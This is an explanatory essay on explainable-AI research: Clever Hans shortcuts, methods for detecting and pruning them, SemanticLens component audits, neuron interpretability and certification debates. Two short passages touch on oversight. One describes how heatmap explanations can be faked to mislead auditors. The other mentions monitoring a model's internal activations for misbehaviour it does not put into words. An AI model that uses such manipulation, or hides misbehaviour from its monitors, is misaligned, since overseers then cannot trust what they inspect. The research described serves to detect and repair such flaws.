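Anders, Weber and colleagues extended the method to ImageNet's 1,000 classes in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019; journal version 2022). Their version ranks classes by how clearly the groups separate, so that a person can check the most suspicious classes first. To test it, they coloured 20% of the examples of one handwritten digit and trained a network on the result, then did the same for each of the other nine digits. SpRAy detected most of the networks that had learned the colour but missed some, including the one trained with coloured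 eights.

A clear separation doesn't prove a flaw either. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups were ordinary pictures of trunks. The third contained men's upper bodies. Anders and colleagues judged this to be a Clever Hans feature, though someone else might call it reasonable context. They acknowledge that their judgements were subjective and that a person still has to make the final decision. SpRAy therefore reduces the amount of inspection but can't determine what counts as a legitimate reason.

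### Do half of AI systems cheat?

The claim that half of AI systems "cheat" comes from a joint press release for the 2019 study, reproduced in Bernstein Network's *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019). In it, Müller called it "quite conceivable" that "as many as half of the AI systems currently in use" relied on Clever Hans strategies, and asked for a systematic investigation. The figure is Müller's guess, since the study examined only two image classifiers and networks for two Atari games and did not sample the systems in use.

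### Models trained without labels

The horse classifier learned from pictures that people had labelled. Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model usually trained on data without task labels. The model turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, which other developers use to build their own classifiers. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; journal version 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for Clever Hans effects in such models.

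They trained a classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images, to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 88.6%, with both classes weighted equally. But it classified every X-ray from an older US collection correctly, while its accuracy was 75.2% on the more varied collection that supplied all the COVID cases. It misclassified 40% of the negative X-rays from that varied collection as COVID, which was ten of only 25 in the test set.

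To find the cause, the researchers used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that shows which pairs of patches make two pictures similar in the model's representation. PubMedCLIP treated COVID X-rays as similar largely because they had similar written annotations. This flaw may not explain all ten errors, because nearly all the negative training pictures came from the older collection, and the classifier could also have learned to tell the two collections apart. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a related finding by Haynes and colleagues that covering the lungs did not affect the performance of certain COVID classifiers.

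The tests on everyday photographs are more convincing because the researchers controlled the change. A classifier built on CLIP, the general model on which PubMedCLIP is based, identified eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, but this fell to 80.5% when the researchers put a logo on every picture. The accuracy of an ordinary network trained with labels fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two other models trained without labels, did not respond to the logo, but in pictures of fish they responded to the people holding the fish. On a rebalanced set containing only pictures with people, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins' from 83.1% to 75.6%.

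Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these flaws more to the training methods than to the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, and text and faces in the pictures help with this matching. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise when two crops come from the same picture, and a person in the middle is often enough to link them.

They also tested models that detect faulty products by comparing them with pictures of good ones. A simple model called D2Neighbors missed 4% of the defects, but 26% when the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths out fine noise. The model had been relying on that noise, so removing it made more defective products look normal. The researchers say they show "for the first time" that such effects are widespread in learning without labels, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already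 found them in every anomaly detector it tested. The new part is mainly the work on foundation models.

A flaw in a foundation model can affect every classifier built on it. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* therefore calls such models a "single point of failure". Kauffmann and colleagues recommend repairing the foundation model itself, because developers who corrected each classifier separately would have to do so again for every new use.

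### Removing a known flaw

The obvious repair is to delete the affected pictures and train again, but this also discards useful data, and retraining a large model is expensive. Anders and colleagues instead change how the network handles the unwanted feature. They collect examples with and without it and find the direction v in the network's activations that best separates the two sets. A new step inside the network then replaces each set of activations a with

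a − v(v·a) + v(v·z)

where v has length one and z is the average for clean pictures. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the watermark affects only the second. If a watermarked picture produces (4, 7) and clean pictures average 1 on the second neuron, the corrected activations are (4, 1). This requires no retraining, but it assumes that the direction carries nothing else of value. That can be wrong, as with the channel for watermarks that also detected a puma's whiskers.

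Their other method adds the feature to pictures of every class and continues training, so that the feature no longer helps to tell the classes apart. In tests on 100 ImageNet classes, this didn't visibly reduce ordinary accuracy. When the researchers added a jigsaw pattern to every picture, accuracy collapsed for a network given the same extra training without the correction, but recovered to about 50% for the corrected network. The method made almost no difference for a watermark on pictures of rubbish trucks, though that watermark had done little harm.

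*Reveal to Revise* (2023) combines detection and repair in a cycle. The developer finds a weakness with SpRAy or CRP, marks the affected pictures and the location of the unwanted feature, corrects the model, and tests it on pictures with the feature added. The developer repeats the cycle until no further weakness turns up. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) adapts this to medical data, where marking every affected picture takes a lot of time. The method uses the first marked examples to find the feature's direction, then searches the remaining pictures for affected ones the developer missed.

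### Pruning before anyone finds the flaw

These repairs require examples of the flaw. A hospital that obtains a model from another company may have only clean pictures, on which every explanation looks sensible. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) address this situation in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*. Their method weakens whatever the clean pictures rarely use. It multiplies the output of each neuron by

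c = m / (m + λ)

where m is the average of the neuron's squared activation on the clean pictures and λ sets the strength of the pruning. With λ = 1, a neuron with m = 9 keeps 90% of its output, while one with m = 0.1 keeps only 9%. A neuron may serve both good and bad strategies, so a second version prunes combinations of neurons that tend to be active together.

They tested this second version on a language model that classifies film reviews. They had added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive training reviews, and the model learned to treat it as a sign of a positive review. When every test review contained the sentence, the model did no better than guessing. Pruning raised its accuracy on these reviews to 88.8% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary reviews by 2.3 percentage points.

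The table compares this result with the repairs by Kauffmann and colleagues, who removed CLIP's text-sensitive channels and blurred the defect detectors' input. PatchCore is a more sophisticated defect detector than D2Neighbors. The detectors have F1 scores, which account for both missed defects and false alarms. The best possible score is 1.

| Model | Test change | Before repair: ordinary → changed | After repair: ordinary → changed |
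|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trucks | Logo on every picture | 85.0% → 80.5% | 85.2% → 85.0% |
| D2Neighbors, defects | Smoother resizing | 0.92 → 0.80 | 0.94 → 0.93 |
| PatchCore, defects | Smoother resizing | 0.92 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.96 |
| Film reviews | Added sentence | 92.4% → 50% | 90.1% → 88.8% |

Pruning worked less well on skin lesions. Some pictures of moles in the ISIC collection contain coloured patches, and the model had learned to use them. Pruning raised accuracy on pictures with patches by more than 10 percentage points without lowering it on clean ones, but the patches still caused errors. Retraining on clean pictures barely helped. In a test with mountain bikes, where the flaw was small, no method improved on the original model.

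The user also has to choose how strongly to prune without being able to measure the flaw. On handwritten digits, the recommended setting reduced accuracy by about 4%, although a gentler one would have removed the flaw without reducing accuracy.

### Flaws that explanations miss

Linhardt and colleagues were partly responding to *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), the most direct challenge to this use of XAI. Adebayo's team trained models on data with artificial flaws, so that they knew what each model relied on, and tested three kinds of explanation, including heatmaps. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know which flaw to look for, especially if the flaw was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes made a model appear to use a misleading feature when it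 didn't.

The aeroplane padding case shows that explanations can sometimes reveal a flaw nobody suspected. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues, against Adebayo and colleagues, that some explanations may reveal such flaws. But neither shows that a search will find every flaw, and some flaws have no particular location for a heatmap to highlight. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) gives the example of a model that is sensitive to geometric changes in a picture.

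Linhardt and colleagues largely accept the criticism. They agree that a model can pass inspection and still be flawed, and they offer pruning to reduce the damage. They even tested blur as the misleading feature, and the second version of their method kept accuracy high, although only on handwritten digits. Pruning doesn't address false alarms. To check for those, a developer can remove the suspected feature from the picture and see whether the model's answer changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horses.

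## Auditable AI: can explanation support safety and certification?

One way to look for flaws that nobody suspects is to inspect every component of a model. Researchers at Fraunhofer HHI want to make this routine, and their case has three premises:

1. A good test score does not show that a model's reasons are sound.
2. Engineers trust an aircraft because they know what each part does and have checked it.
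3. Software can now describe the components of a neural network automatically.

They conclude that people can audit a model part by part, comparing each component with stated requirements.

### Medicines, aircraft and three waves

In *Explainable AI*, an undated Plattform Lernende Systeme interview, Samek raises a common objection to the first premise, which is that good testing should be enough for AI because people already take medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands. He answers that developers measured only performance for years, and that explanation methods then revealed models that scored well by relying on spurious cues, such as the horse classifier.

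That is a good argument against the tests developers were using, but not against testing in general. The horse classifier would probably have done badly on pictures from another archive, which would have exposed the problem without a heatmap. Drug companies also have to do more than report one score. They run controlled trials and watch for side effects after approval. In the horse case, the heatmap was mainly useful for showing the researchers what to test.

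Samek compared neural networks to the Airbus A340-600, which has over four million parts. He told Fraunhofer HHI in July 2025 that engineers must understand and document the function and reliability of each part, whereas little is known about individual neurons. But an inspector can check an aircraft part against a specification written before it was made, while a neuron has no specification because training adjusts the whole network at once. Manufacturers also test-fly the finished aircraft, since sound parts can still interact badly. The comparison therefore supports checking components in addition to testing the whole model.

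Samek presents component checks as the third of three waves of XAI research. The first, from 2012 to 2018, explained individual predictions, with LRP as its main Berlin method. The second, from 2018 to 2023, studied what models had learned. For example, researchers used CRP to visualise the concepts behind a network's Alzheimer's diagnoses and compared them with brain regions known to medicine. The third wave began in 2023 and aims to understand the whole model systematically. In his 2025 slides, *Inspecting AI Like Engineers*, Samek calls this wave "Understand Everything", a goal that has not yet been reached. The dates are rough, because other researchers were already interpreting single neurons in image networks before 2018.

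### How SemanticLens describes a component

The method behind the third premise is SemanticLens. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, describe a procedure with these steps:

1. Collect the pictures that activate a component most strongly, and use CRP to crop each one to the part that mattered. In the ImageNet tests, 30 pictures per component were enough.
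2. Feed the crops to a foundation model such as CLIP, which places pictures and texts in the same mathematical space, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the word "dog". The average position of the crops becomes the component's position, a vector ϑ.
3. Search for a concept by typing a word or supplying a picture. The program ranks the components by how close they are to it.
4. Label each component with the closest concept from a list.
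5. Compare models, which is possible because their components all lie in the same space.

The program measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It then subtracts the component's similarity to an empty text:

score = cos(ϑ, concept) − cos(ϑ, empty text)

Suppose a neuron has a similarity of 0.31 to "palm tree" and 0.24 to the empty text. Its score is the difference, 0.07, so the neuron can receive the label. If no concept on the list had a similarity above 0.22, every score would be negative and the neuron would stay unlabelled.

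In an audit, the user writes one list of valid concepts and another of spurious ones. For each list, the audit keeps each component's highest score, and CRP measures how much the component matters for the prediction. Dreyer and colleagues tried this on ResNet50v2, an ImageNet classifier, for the class "ox". The network relied on curved horns, but also on palm trees, carts and Indian people, because many training pictures showed farmers ploughing with oxen.

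They then generated pictures that contained these spurious features but no ox. With only one feature, the network's ox score separated these pictures from real ox pictures almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). With all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. The researchers also examined 26 other classes and found none in which the network relied on valid concepts alone. For example, it used snow to recognise shovels and children to recognise screwdrivers.

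In the ox audit, the researchers had to look at the pictures to identify the neurons for palm trees, Indian people and watermarks, which had matched nothing on the original list of labels. Samek nevertheless says in his slides that SemanticLens needs no "human in the loop anymore". Fraunhofer HHI's *SemanticLens* more cautiously mentions "minimal human input".

The labels also depend on how accurately the foundation model interprets images. CLIP has flaws, such as the sensitivity to logos that Kauffmann and colleagues found. If CLIP misinterprets the images that activate a neuron, the neuron gets the wrong label, and the audit has no automatic way to detect the error.

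Dreyer and colleagues checked some of CLIP's judgements against people's. They defined a component's clarity as the average similarity between its example pictures, and its polysemanticity as how far two clusters of those pictures differ in meaning. In studies with more than 218 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, both measures and a third, for similarity, had correlations above 0.74 with human ratings. Transformers had less clear components than the older ResNets, which is a problem because transformers now dominate AI. CRP was not yet available for image transformers, so the researchers had to approximate it.

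### The melanoma test

In his slides, Samek asks whether a skin cancer model follows the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to recognise melanoma by eye. The letters stand for asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. Dreyer and colleagues translated these criteria into features visible in a picture, such as a ragged border or a blue-white veil. A single picture cannot show a mole evolving, so they used a crusty surface for E.

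They used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions to audit a VGG-16 network, which had been trained on a public image collection to separate melanoma from other skin conditions. The network had learned parts of the rule, with neurons for several valid signs, including the blue-white veil and irregular streaks. But it was not following the rule, because it also had neurons for red skin, blue plasters and rulers. Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "other", and rulers slightly more towards "melanoma".

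The researchers then tried two repairs. In the first, they switched off the 40 neurons they had linked to spurious features, out of 512 in the layer before the output. In the second, they removed affected pictures and retrained the network with artificial plasters, rulers and red tints added at random. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean pictures, with accuracy on melanoma rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

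The repairs differed much more on pictures with added artefacts. With the 40 neurons removed, a red tint still reduced accuracy on non-melanoma pictures by over 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artefacts. The audit had found a real fault, but much of the unwanted influence evidently also ran through neurons that the researchers had judged harmless or had not labelled.

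### Are neurons the right parts?

A part-by-part audit is easiest if each neuron has one function. But many neurons respond to unrelated things, and Anthropic (2023) shared the then common view that the neuron is therefore not "a natural unit for human understanding". One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses each neuron to represent several concepts. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. SemanticLens can also label the resulting features, though Dreyer and colleagues concentrated on neurons.

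In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles", Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about another 7% have two related jobs. In Cammarata's view, many apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

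Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether short descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour. Another model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, although the paper still found some neurons "genuinely polysemantic". Earlier that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had shown that neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing a model's calculations as sparse autoencoder features, so the autoencoder may often be unnecessary.

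In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" for two unrelated kinds of input, those about the author of the fourth Gospel and those about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. SemanticLens labels components by their inputs, so it could easily describe such a neuron as a mixture of unrelated concepts.

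These findings make single neurons a more reasonable choice than they seemed in 2023, at least in language models. Auditing them all would still be hard. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. An aircraft has more parts than that, but the combination of neurons a model needs changes from token to token.

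Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose whole networks. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted towards work that can help safety within 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activations for misbehaviour it doesn't put into words. The shift reflects a judgement about urgency and doesn't show that full decomposition is impossible.

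### What would make an explanation correct?

An auditor also needs to know whether an explanation is correct. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that XAI researchers have mostly failed to define what makes an explanation correct. They say researchers design an algorithm first, then treat whatever it highlights as important by definition. Stefan Haufe is also at TU Berlin, so some of the sharpest criticism of the Berlin methods comes from the same university.

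The main example is the suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the target but helps the model use another feature. Suppose a model has to predict Y from two inputs, where X2 is independent of Y and X1 = Y − X2. The best model adds the inputs, because X1 + X2 = Y. If Y = 1 and X2 = 3, then X1 = −2. The basic LRP rule gives X1 a relevance of −2 and X2 a relevance of 3, so all the positive relevance goes to the input that is independent of Y. A deletion test doesn't reveal the problem, because setting X2 to zero changes the output from 1 to −2, which makes X2 look important.

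Haufe and colleagues also give a medical example, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model will use age to correct the reading, and a heatmap may then present age as a reason for the diagnosis. Methods other than LRP have this problem too. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for many popular methods and found that most of them assign importance to suppressor variables such as age.

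Müller contributed to this line of criticism, though he did not co-write either paper. He wrote *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) with Rick Wilming, Céline Budding and Haufe. They built test data with known answers and found that many popular methods performed poorly when suppressors were present.

A defender of LRP can fairly reply that relevance is supposed to show what a model uses, and the model does use X2. But this limits what an auditor can conclude from relevance. If LRP assigns high relevance to an applicant's sex in a hiring model, the model may be discriminating, or it may be removing the effect of sex from another feature. To tell which, an auditor has to understand the data as well as the model. In the melanoma test, the red tint changed the model's answers, which settled the matter.

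Explanations can also be faked. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, including Müller, changed pictures so slightly that people would hardly notice and the network's output stayed almost constant, yet the heatmap became whatever the researchers wanted, including the words "this explanation was manipulated". This works because a network's output can curve sharply around a picture, so a tiny change to the picture hardly changes the score but greatly changes its slope, on which many explanations depend. The researchers derived a limit on how far such manipulation can go and proposed defences. Since a company under audit has a motive to look good, auditors should choose the test pictures and compute the explanations themselves.

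Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by not using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. She argued in 2019 that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because one that was would be the model itself. She prefers models that people can read directly, and disputes that they have to be less accurate. Haufe and colleagues answer that readable models have the suppressor problem too, since someone reading the formula X1 + X2 can't tell from it that X2 is unrelated to Y. Rudin's proposal does remove the doubt about whether the explanation matches the model, which is a large part of an auditor's difficulty. It is harder to apply to large language models, which have no readable substitute of similar ability.

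### Auditable, verifiable and certifiable

A system is auditable if outsiders can examine it against stated requirements, and verifiable if they can establish whether a particular claim about it is true. Certification also requires a standard, agreed tests, a pass mark and a body with the authority to confirm the result. In a 2025 article, Fraunhofer HHI calls SemanticLens a step towards "auditable" AI, and Samek has called for "verifiable AI". In his slides, he uses "validated and certified" only for technical systems that humans design.

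HHI has worked on AI auditing with the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity agency, and TÜV-Verband, the association of the TÜV companies, which inspect cars, lifts and other equipment. Samek co-wrote their first paper, *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues, 2021), which grew out of a Berlin workshop in October 2020. It outlines how to examine an AI system over its whole life cycle and the limits of such an examination. A second paper with the same title, by BSI, TÜV-Verband and Fraunhofer HHI (2022), introduced a "Certification Readiness Matrix", which sets the stages of a system's life cycle against technical aspects and takes the conditions of each use into account. In slides a year later, BSI (2023) still described audit methods and tools as missing or not practical enough.

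BSI has since published a draft audit framework called A5. According to the security consultancy usd, A5's first criteria form a baseline for any AI technology, and the audit procedure follows an international standard for assurance reports. Such general criteria are unlikely to depend on labelling neurons.

The EU AI Act doesn't require that either. Providers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also provide technical documentation, human oversight and suitable levels of accuracy and robustness. People affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Before sale, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment. The provider may often carry this out itself, but many medical devices need an outside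 body. SemanticLens could supply evidence for such an assessment, but the Act doesn't prescribe a particular XAI method. According to Fraunhofer HHI's *Trustworthy AI*, the institute prioritises these assessments in its evaluation work, especially in health care.

Müller, Samek and Lapuschkin emphasize different things. In an interview from around 2020 (Duppé, *The Berlin Institute for Foundations of Learning and Data BIFOLD*), Müller called it "highly dangerous" when models predict well for nonsensical reasons. He wanted transparency so that engineers could improve their models. He supported new data protection rules but warned against killing the "delicate plant" of young companies. Samek has moved closer to inspection. In 2022 he told BIFOLD that he wanted to go beyond explaining models and develop mechanisms for checking them, and in 2025 he predicted a shift from purely post-hoc analysis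 to explanations that let people intervene. Lapuschkin's position is clearest in work he co-wrote. The SemanticLens paper ties safety to verifying internal components, but acknowledges that the method still needs better evaluation measures and has not yet been applied to generative models. In 2025 he and Samek also co-wrote a German article on requirements and testing tools for medical AI.

Samek and 26 co-authors also wrote the 2024 "XAI 2.0" manifesto, which lists 28 open problems in nine categories. According to Fraunhofer HHI, it criticises research that focuses too narrowly on methods and calls for more attention to how people design, evaluate and use explanations. Haufe and colleagues are more specific. They want researchers to first establish what a doctor, developer or regulator needs to know, then define a correct answer, and only then build a method to find it.
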